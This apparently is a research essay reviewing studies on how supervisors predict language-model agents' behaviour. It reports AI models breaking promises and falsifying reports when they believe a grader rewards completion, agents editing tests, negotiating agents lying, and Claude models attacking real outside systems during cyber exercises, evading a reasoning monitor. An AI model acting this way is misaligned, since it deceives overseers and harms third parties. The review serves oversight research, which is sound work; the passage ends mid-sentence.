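Supervisors sometimes let an agent decide what to do next, and may predict its choice by imagining what they would choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models, each of which played 50 times, in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player freely chose one of six potions, then guessed which two or four ingredients it needed and in what order. A correct guess produced the potion, and a wrong one left the flask empty. Afterwards, people took a surprise test on all the recipes, and the models took the same test.

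People explored gradually. They guessed correctly 40% of the time while learning and 64% of the time in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people while learning but did worse in the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. These two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose easy, two-ingredient potions more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the closest to people, choosing easy potions and repeating its choices about as often as they did. It got nearly everything right in the test on the six potions, but its runs varied less than people's. Asking models to reason step by step or to act like a human participant did not eliminate these differences.

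Molinaro and colleagues liken the repetition to reward hacking, or exploiting an easy source of positive feedback. It could also be good planning. Most people apparently wanted to learn all six recipes, but if GPT-5's goal was to produce a potion on every turn, repeating a known recipe was the best way to do it. Someone who expected GPT-5 to explore would then have been mistaken about its goal, not its rationality. The study didn't ask anyone to predict whether GPT-5 would explore. Runs of the same model were much alike, so an observer who had watched a few could probably have predicted the next one without knowing the model's goal.

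### What past behavior leaves open

Even someone who knows an agent's goal, and knows that it plans perfectly, may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that act on an internal model of cause and effect. Their basic result makes three assumptions:

- The agent chooses whichever action its internal model predicts will serve its goal best.
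- In the familiar setting, the model is right about the effects of every action.
- The observer has seen how each action turns out in that setting and how well each outcome serves the goal.

These assumptions are generous to the observer. What remains unknown is what the agent believes would happen if something changed.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to get better. Two in five patients have healthy blood pressure, and A works for half of them while B works for all of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B.

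Now suppose that every patient starts taking another drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure. Will the AI still prefer B?

1. Nothing changes for the 40% whose blood pressure was already healthy. B works for all of them and A for half, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points.
2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. They may differ from the first group in other ways, so the AI could believe that only B would work for them, that only A would, or anything in between.
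3. In the AI's internal model, B's overall lead could therefore be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points.

Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both fit everything the observer has seen and lead to opposite choices.

| Situation | A works for | B works for | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new drug | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the drug, if the AI believes it helps B | 20% | 80% | B |
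| With the drug, if the AI believes it helps A | 80% | 40% | A |

Past behavior is sometimes more informative. Suppose that only one patient in ten had unhealthy blood pressure and that B led by 20 points among the rest. That lead would be worth 18 points overall, and the unknown results for the other tenth could reduce it by at most 10, so the observer could be sure that the AI would keep choosing B. Seeing the agent in more settings also helps. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, the agent's record doesn't rule out either treatment. Nor does it if the AI is pursuing some other outcome and the observer doesn't know how that outcome is related to recovery.

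The same thing could happen with two coding agents that both want the developer to accept their changes. A reviewer has read every change so far, and both agents have always repaired the program instead of editing the tests. One believes an automatic check would catch an edited test if the reviewer were away, and the other believes nothing would, so their records will differ only once the reviewer is away.

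This result covers only what an observer can predict with certainty, and an observer can often make a good guess without being certain. For example, someone who thinks that all patients with healthy blood pressure respond alike has a reason to predict B. An observer may also be able to read the agent's written reasoning, which the proof doesn't consider. But real agents have less accurate models than the proof assumes and don't always choose the best action. Bellot and colleagues show that relaxing either assumption leaves more possibilities open.

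### Models that side with their grader

Training can produce agents that have different goals but behave the same way until their circumstances change. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's output with a grader, often an automatic one, and adjust the model toward outputs that score well. A model whose goal is what its developers intended and a model whose goal is a high score will act the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. An observer could therefore watch thousands of such actions without learning which goal the model has.

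In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these goals by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then worked on a coding task in which the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but can finish only by using it.

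The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the agent could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also instilled beliefs about which harmless coding styles the grader preferred, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions of o3 followed these supposed preferences more than earlier versions did, although the evidence was mixed on some tests.

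Someone who had seen only the late version that believed the grader rewards honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and might have concluded that it valued honesty. Yet the late version is easier to predict than the early one for anyone who knows what it believes about the grader. Treating it as a planner works fairly well once the observer knows its actual goal.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The versions of o3 they tested were unfinished, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

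### What an agent says about its situation

An agent's own account of its beliefs can also be misleading. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

In July, Anthropic had explained three of these incidents by saying that the models apparently attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. This explanation is a typical use of the intentional stance, combining an expected goal with a false belief, and the models' written reasoning supported it. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

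Anthropic had meanwhile rerun the models from various points in the incidents with altered evidence. If a false belief explained the attacks, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped them. Clearer signs made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

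A different explanation applies to Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns. An observer who attributed the same false belief to all three models would have expected the same warning to stop them all.

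Automated monitors can also make this mistake. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. The four incidents involved only seven runs, all without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, but an observer would have overestimated how much weight they gave to possible harm.

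### Whether naming the goal improves the forecast

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend attributing goals to agents. They argue that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half "far better than without this hypothesis", and they say this usually holds in their own experiments. They cite Dennett in support but don't compare forecasts made with and without assuming a goal.

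Their experiments do offer indirect evidence. In a simulated company, language-model agents divided up work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had privately said they didn't want to work with a colleague named Bob, but one of them had to. Their agents received only a broad instruction to handle the assignments, yet 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Both agents tried this in 65 of the 70 runs, and 54 of those 65 runs ended without a valid assignment, mostly because neither agent gave way. An observer who had worked out the agents' goal early could therefore have predicted the usual outcome.

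Knowing the goal was less helpful for predicting how an agent would pursue it. Of the 135 agents, 41 made false claims, 66 misled others using true facts, and 28 did neither. Observers could also have predicted most of the stalemates without knowing the reason, using the simpler rule that an agent keeps claiming a task once it has claimed it.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that knowing an agent's goal helps predict its behavior. Alice's agent could accept a 4 p.m. appointment that clashed with a meeting with Bob. When Alice had no objection to Bob, agents usually offered to move the appointment. When she did, GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as fixed and used it as an excuse in eight of ten runs. Knowing the goal would have helped an observer foresee that change, while a rule about persistence would not have. But Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 used the excuse in at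 most two of ten runs, so the observer would also have needed to know which model was running.

A direct test would stop recorded runs halfway and ask some observers to name the agent's goal before forecasting the rest. Other observers would see only how often agents had taken each action in earlier runs. Naming the goal may be difficult. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested programs as observers. The best of four methods identified an agent's goal 36% of the time from the first half of its path and 56% from the whole path.

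Goal-based forecasts would also have to compete with methods that don't use goals. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained programs on a reasoning model's runs. From a single record of the model's reasoning, these programs forecast how likely it is to give the same answer again and how its answer would change if part of the input were missing. The programs don't need an explanation of the model's goals or how it works.

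## How well people predict language models

A program can learn to predict a language model's behavior from thousands of past runs, but a supervisor usually has only the instructions, a few earlier results and whatever the model has written. Researchers have scored people's predictions mainly for language models that answer single questions. For agents, they have mostly recorded what surprised people, without first asking them for a prediction.

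### Predicting the answer to a related question

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's answer to a related question after seeing its answer and explanation for the first one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A participant then predicts whether GPT-4 will say that pork belly is also hard to find there. The explanation implies that it will, but GPT-4 says no, so a participant who believed the explanation would predict the wrong answer.

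The test covers only part of the intentional stance. The participant attributes a belief to the model (pork is scarce in Casablanca) and assumes the model will apply it consistently. But the model has no goal and no effort to save, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that people think of it as a rational planner.

Chen and colleagues found that the predictions people drew from explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about 80% of the time. Participants had to work out what each explanation logically implied about the model's answers to follow-up questions. The researchers dropped follow-up questions about which the explanation implied nothing, including about 40% of those in the factual task, so the result doesn't measure how well people forecast in general. Explanations that people found more plausible were no better a guide to the model's other answers.

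In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared people's predictions of GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The 28 volunteers were all university students, and most used language models frequently. In the first phase, they saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

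Accuracy depended far more on the type of follow-up than on whether participants had an explanation.

| How the follow-up differed from the first question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Imaginary condition meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
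| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Word such as "all" changed to "some" | 82% | 84% |

People did worse than the 50% expected from chance when the follow-up question added an imaginary condition, such as whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea if sea level were 4,000 meters higher. They may have wrongly expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, or wrongly expected it to change that answer, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two mistakes. People did best when the question had barely changed, and many explained that they had expected the same answer again. Always predicting the first answer would probably have worked well on those questions too.

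The overall gain of two percentage points is well within sampling error. Hong and Roth describe 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each, or 350 predictions per phase, but they also mention 100 questions of each type, which could mean 700. Even with 700 independent predictions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Reliably detecting a two-point gain would take about 9,000 independent predictions per phase, or fewer if the study compared each participant's answers to the same question with and without the explanation.

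Confidence rose much more, though the instructions may have contributed. They described the explanation as covering "the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question", but GPT-4 had written it about the first question. Participants who took the instructions literally had good reason to be confident. Some participants also changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and thought it showed what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

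### Why language models seem to gain more from explanations

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, much more than for people. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose. In one typical comparison, the weaker model guessed 44% of the time without explanations and 77% with them, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 81% to 85%. As with the human participants, explanations mostly made it more willing to commit to an answer.

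Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by requiring a prediction every time. Five language models predicted the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most questions were about a described person, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model wrote them. The lower part of that range is compatible with the human results. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict without using the explanation, in which case their scores are a poor substitute for human predictions.

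Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (for example, Gemini's explanation in place of Claude's). The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors on average, and the replacements removed 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model gave it. This somewhat supports predicting a model's next answer by working out why a reasonable agent would have given the previous one, at least when the two questions are very similar.

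The method fails when something other than the sensible reason drives the model's choice. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Its two choices fit a preference for sparing women better than they fit the principle it gave, so a forecaster could have been right to expect a consistent preference but wrong about which one.

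### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which gives a supervisor more to read than a short explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people understand this working, using grade-school math problems solved by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Eighty people with university degrees read the working up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers had found the right answer by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and having the model write the later sentence again, with randomness switched off.

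Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They scored 21% on Qwen3's reasoning and 38% on DeepSeek's. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but only 40% of those answers were right. Participants evidently shared an idea of how the reasoning fitted together, but it was often wrong.

One question was which earlier sentence led a model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters" while solving a problem about James, a runner who does several 60-meter sprints a week. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting that sentence led the model to write something else. Deleting the earlier sentence that stated the distance, an obvious choice, made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the problem.

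People who read the text as a rational argument will look for the sentence that supplies a reason, and here that was the wrong way to predict the model. But the test concerned the wording of a single sentence, and the deletion may not have changed the model's solution. Someone could fail this test completely and still predict that the model would calculate the distance correctly. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the text to trace each step than against using it to predict the outcome.

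### Predicting a chatbot's traits from its instructions

People who set up a chatbot have to predict its behavior before they can observe it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to it, participants predicted where it would fall on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as unempathetic to empathetic and sycophantic to honest.

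The researchers compared these ratings with a measurement taken inside the model, a small version of Llama 3.2. For empathy, they first had the model answer questions under instructions to be warm and under instructions to be cold. They then averaged its internal activity for each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to empathy. A chatbot's empathy score is how far its activity points in that direction at the last token of the participant's instructions.

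Predicted and measured empathy correlated at 0.68, so participants could tell fairly well which instructions would score higher. Predictions for the other traits also correlated with their scores. But participants expected the chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. The researchers split the eight scales into 16 traits, one of which never registered, and found significant errors on 11 of the other 15. Some of these are the same error counted twice, since a person who expects too much honesty will usually also expect too little sycophancy.

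The researchers calculated the internal score before the conversation began, so it doesn't directly measure the chatbot's behavior, which also depends on what the user says. They checked the scores against the trait levels requested in test instructions, but not against ratings of the participants' conversations. In that check, the requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination. Shorter instructions with the same meaning also produced more extreme scores.

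The bias is therefore much less certain than the correlation, because stretching or shifting a scale can create this kind of bias without changing the correlation. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings to the internal scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. For example, a participant who gave a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy may have been right about how it would talk, even if its internal score was only half the maximum the researchers had found.

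The study also provides little evidence about planning. Someone who writes "be kind" and expects a kind chatbot only has to assume that it works as instructed, which is closer to the design stance. Half of the participants saw a diagram of the internal scores before chatting. Afterwards, they reported more trust in their chatbot than the other half (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but no more confidence that they could predict unintended behavior.

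### What surprises people who use agents

Most of the evidence on agents is about unmet expectations. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who used chatbots but had never used an agent. Each spent an hour trying two of three tasks with OpenAI's Operator, Manus or both. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Participants thought aloud, and an interviewer sometimes asked what they expected to happen next.

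Many participants didn't know what the agent would do in response to a prompt. Shome and colleagues call the resulting hesitation "prompt gambling". Some participants gave only the first step of a task, intending to continue, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long prompts to prevent mistakes. One participant had expected to supply the material for the slides and was pleased when the agent did the research itself. Another was surprised that Manus wrote its slides in HTML, the language of web pages.

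Some comments suggest that participants were thinking about goals and effort. Operator asked one participant to take over the browser to sign in to Google Slides, but the participant thought it wanted them to make the slides and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Another was puzzled that removing a block of text seemed to take longer than creating seven other slides. The deletion would be much less work for a person, so this participant may have expected the same of the agent. These comments don't show that people generally predict agents this way, but they suggest situations worth testing.

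Participants also had trouble recognizing failure. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. When Operator froze without an error message, many didn't realize anything was wrong, and some blamed their own computer. These problems show that the agents were hard to follow, whether or not people assumed they were rational. All the participants were new to agents, and both products date from 2025, so experienced users of current agents might be surprised less often.

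More recent work also studies people's expectations without scoring their predictions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result as successful. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines a delegation failure as an agent behaving differently than its user expected, which would also cover these cases. An agent can therefore produce the result a person predicted in a way they would not have allowed.

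Better records of what an agent did may not solve this. In the last study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped 12 participants find errors in an agent's work faster, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that it improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth found the same pattern for explanations. However, participants in the interface study were judging finished work, not predicting what the agent would do next.

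### Forecasting which coding agent will do better

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) comes closest to testing people's forecasts about coding agents. Sixteen participants each supplied a record of a real session with a coding agent. The researchers used each record to simulate the participant, then had three agents redo part of the session with the simulation, for up to three turns each. Participants predicted how they would rank the agents, then read the three attempts without knowing which agent had made which, and ranked them.

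Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if there were no ties, random predictions would have matched the final ranking for about 2.7 participants and the first choice for about 5.3. The actual numbers were two and six. As a group, the participants predicted their own rankings no better than chance, though 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate ability to do so.

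The 16 users tended to overrate the larger models, and 12 of them concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. They had misjudged how much ability the task required, which isn't evidence of whether people expect agents to plan. The outcome was also each user's opinion of a few turns, and some rankings may have changed only because the attempts were hard to tell apart.

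Agents' own forecasts aren't a reliable alternative. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant.

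### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the effort an action required or the agent's beliefs to see whether people's forecasts changed as a planner's behavior would. Such a test would need to collect people's forecasts of a language-model agent's actions and compare them with the forecasts of several simple models for the same runs.

Researchers could record a coding agent working on bugs that make a test fail and pause each recording before the agent changes any file. Participants would see the agent's instructions, permissions and actions so far. They would estimate the probability of each possible next step, such as repairing the program, editing the test, or stopping to report a problem, and the probability that the test will pass at the end. Some bugs would be one-letter typos, and others would take days to find. The agent could edit the tests in some versions but not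 in others.

Three models would forecast the same runs:

- The planner model would use inverse planning to infer the agent's goal from its actions so far, then favor whichever action reaches that goal at the lowest cost.
- The script model would apply a fixed rule, such as editing the test whenever it fails, however hard the bug is.
- The past-frequency model would predict each action as often as the same agent had taken it on other tasks.

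An invented example shows why the comparison needs two scores. Suppose the agent edits the test in 30% of runs when the bug is easy and 40% when it is hard. The last column gives each forecast's average squared error. Lower is better, and the best possible score is 0.225.

| Forecaster | Chance of editing, easy bug | Chance of editing, hard bug | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 10% | 70% | 0.290 |
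| Planner model | 5% | 80% | 0.336 |
| Script model | 90% | 90% | 0.530 |
| Past-frequency model | 35% | 35% | 0.228 |

The participant's forecasts are closest to the planner model's, so this person seems to expect a planner. But the past-frequency model predicts the agent better, because the bug's difficulty affects this agent much less than the participant thinks. Researchers would need to measure both the accuracy of the forecasts and their match with the planner model to find that the participant forecasts poorly because of this assumption.

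The planner model would need a measure of how much effort each action takes, and the researchers should try two. One would be the time and computing the agent uses, and the other would be participants' own estimates of how much work each action involves. If the participants' estimates explained their forecasts better, people would probably be reasoning like planners but judging effort by human standards, as the comment about deleting text suggests.

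The planner model should be compared with good simpler models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 345,667 recorded runs and found stable patterns of behavior that depended on the underlying language model, even after allowing for the task and the surrounding software. A simpler model that predicts behavior from past frequencies should therefore use frequencies from the same language model. Frequencies are less useful for predicting exact steps. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tried to predict which previously unvisited file or other item a coding agent would turn to next. A formula based on the latest tool output had the right item among its top three guesses 33% of the time, compared with 7% for one based on frequencies in the repository. A script such as "open whatever the last error message mentioned" could therefore be a strong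 alternative to the planner model.

The researchers should also continue each paused run many times. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they asked two of their models each question repeatedly to find out how well a perfect predictor could do. Most of the prediction errors did not come from the models' inconsistency. For agents, the same check would separate forecasts that failed because the person misunderstood the agent from those that failed because the next action was close to random.

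Finally, some participants should see the same recordings with the agent described as a human contractor. Jha and colleagues' results suggest that people may look for a goal by default in human players too, so a tendency to expect planning may not be specific to AI. If people made the same forecasts for both, they would be applying a general habit to the agent, but if they expected the agent to respond more strongly than the contractor to the difficulty of the bug, they would be treating it as more of a rational planner than they would a person.

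## What this means for people who oversee agents

Supervisors have to predict what agents will do without waiting for that experiment. Someone who gives a coding agent a failing test makes such predictions when deciding what to delegate, whether to approve a plan, which steps to check, and when to stop the agent. These predictions could be wrong if the supervisor assumes that the agent is a consistent planner pursuing the assigned goal, or that it has no goal at all. A few experiments have tested people overseeing language-model agents, but none measured which assumption people made, so linking their mistakes to either one requires some inference.

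### Deciding what to delegate

Supervisors often try an agent on a few tasks before relying on it. This would be enough if the agent were a consistent planner with the right goal and enough skill, because it would do equally well next time. But suppose it fails a quarter of its runs at random. Then about 42% of supervisors who tried it three times would see a perfect record (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42), and a quarter of their later runs would fail.

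The table shows how often agents with different failure rates would produce a perfect record.

| Runs observed | Fails 25% of runs | Fails 10% of runs | Fails 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 24% | 59% | 95% |
| 11 | 4% | 31% | 90% |
| 29 | 0.02% | 5% | 75% |

A supervisor who starts out thinking an agent is equally likely to have a 1% or a 25% failure rate should be only 70% confident in the 1% rate after three runs without a failure. The chance of seeing no failures drops below 5% after 11 runs for an agent that fails 25% of the time, and after 29 runs for one that fails 10% of the time.

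These figures assume that the runs are independent and that later tasks resemble the trials. An agent that always fails on a quarter of tasks would also pass three randomly chosen ones 42% of the time, and repeating those three would not show how it does on the rest. Trying several tasks several times each is therefore better than repeating one.

A supervisor who assumes that the agent has no goal makes a different mistake, treating its failure rate as fixed. If an agent edits tests only when it doubts that it can repair the program, thirty clean runs on one-letter typos won't help much in predicting what it will do with a bug that takes a week to find. Someone who had considered the agent's goal and beliefs would expect it to edit tests more often on the harder bug.

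### Approving a plan

Some agents present a plan and wait for approval. A supervisor who sees the agent as a rational planner may assume that approving the plan is the same as approving what the agent then does. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for six everyday tasks. The agent's plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted that each plan could lead to a correct outcome if carried out.

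The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit the plans nor intervene later.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

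Trust barely varied, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. Across all four groups, only 3% to 27% of participants had what He and colleagues call calibrated trust on the tasks with flawed plans. They based that measure on the quality of the plan, so people counted as wrong if they trusted the credit card plan, which usually worked, and as right if they trusted the trip plan, which almost never worked. Actual results are a better standard for a supervisor, and by that standard people were most wrong about the currency and trip tasks.

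In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so one transaction never happened. Someone who expected the agent to pursue its assigned goal would have predicted both transactions. The tutorial had explained how steps became actions, so a participant who remembered it could have foreseen the omission by reasoning from how the software was designed (the design stance). In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Overall, 235 of the 717 cases (33%) with a high-quality plan ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the agent got the details of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid one.

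A supervisor who sees no goal behind an agent's plan might ignore the plan, even though it is useful evidence. The worst plans, mostly from the currency task, led to correct results 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for middling plans and 66.7% for the best. A bad plan therefore predicted failure much more reliably than a good plan predicted success. If the coding agent plans to change the expected value in the test, the supervisor should find out why, but a plan to repair the program doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the test alone.

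### Choosing which steps to check

A supervisor can't examine everything a fast agent does. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with manipulative designs, such as preselected consent boxes and false claims that a product was nearly sold out. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recorded runs, which they could pause. Letting the recording continue meant approving the agent's actions, and skipping the task meant disagreeing with them.

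Participants mostly accepted what Operator did until it surprised them, for example by not scrolling through the terms and conditions. The screen didn't explain Operator's choices, and thirteen participants said they had to guess the reasons. One asked why it had bought a particular product and added, "I assume (it's) the cheapest one...correct?" This is limited but direct evidence that people sometimes assume a language-model agent they are supervising has a sensible goal, in this case saving money. People can also rely on such a guess instead of checking. Four participants looked only at the item Operator had selected, and one of them accepted its choice of trash bags, then noticed that the bags might be smaller and said they wouldn't have chosen them.

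People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising an agent than when working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. With preselected boxes, 80% avoided it when supervising and 33% when working alone. When a page made registration look compulsory, the figures were 25% and 40%. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so these percentages are rough.

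Much of the improvement may also have come from the agent. In an earlier phase, Operator on its own avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those 11 included six of the ten designs on which supervised runs did better than people alone. Tang and colleagues would have had to compare the supervised runs with unsupervised runs of the same tasks to measure what the supervisors added.

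Supervisors who assume that an agent plans rationally toward its assigned goal will tend to check steps that look like mistakes and skip steps that look efficient, but an efficient step can be harmful. In the earlier phase, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked. This was the quickest way to finish the task, so a supervisor watching for odd moves would have had no reason to check it. It would be better to check wherever the quickest route conflicts with something the user cares about. In the failing test example, that means checking any change to the test files.

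A supervisor who assumes the agent has no goal can't use one to decide which steps to check, and so has to check them all or choose at random. If an agent takes 200 steps and edits the test in one of them, checking 20 random steps has a 10% chance of finding the edit. Reviewing every change to the test files will find it.

### Deciding when to stop the agent

When an agent does something odd, its supervisor has to predict what it will do next. A supervisor who assumes that the agent is a competent planner with the right goal may suppose it has a good reason for the odd step and let it continue. People made a similar assumption about a dot that kept taking the same detour in a maze. The supervisor may also expect the agent to stop by itself once it notices a risk, but it may not. In Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 carried on until it had unambiguous evidence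 that it was attacking real systems.

A supervisor who assumes the agent has no goal may dismiss an odd step as a glitch and restart the agent with the same instructions. If the step served a goal the supervisor hadn't considered, the agent may well repeat it.

The supervisor doesn't have to settle which explanation is right before acting. If stopping has a cost *C*, and continuing has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* that stopping would prevent, it is better to stop when

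*p* × *H* > *C*.

If stopping an agent wastes 10 minutes and recovering deleted project files would take 50 hours (3,000 minutes), stopping saves time on average when the chance of deletion is above 10 / 3,000, or about 0.3%. Even a supervisor who is 99% sure that the agent has a harmless reason should therefore stop it and look. The calculation changes if stopping is risky, for example when the agent is halfway through moving the files.

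Tang and colleagues' participants were cautious in a similar way, often ending a task when Operator departed from what they expected. This let them avoid manipulations they hadn't recognized. But the study measured whether people avoided the manipulation, so an abandoned task could count as a success. A supervisor who stopped every unusual run would do well on that measure but complete very little work.

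### Whether training helps and experience hurts

Explanations of GPT-4's answers raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, and teaching people how a system works could have a similar effect. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant, and planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five of its suggestions. The assistant suggested sentences on request and was not an agent. Half the participants watched a video about how to use it, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

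The people who had learned how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.67). They also accepted more faulty suggestions for the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made them trust it too much, but they urge caution, and there are several reasons for it:

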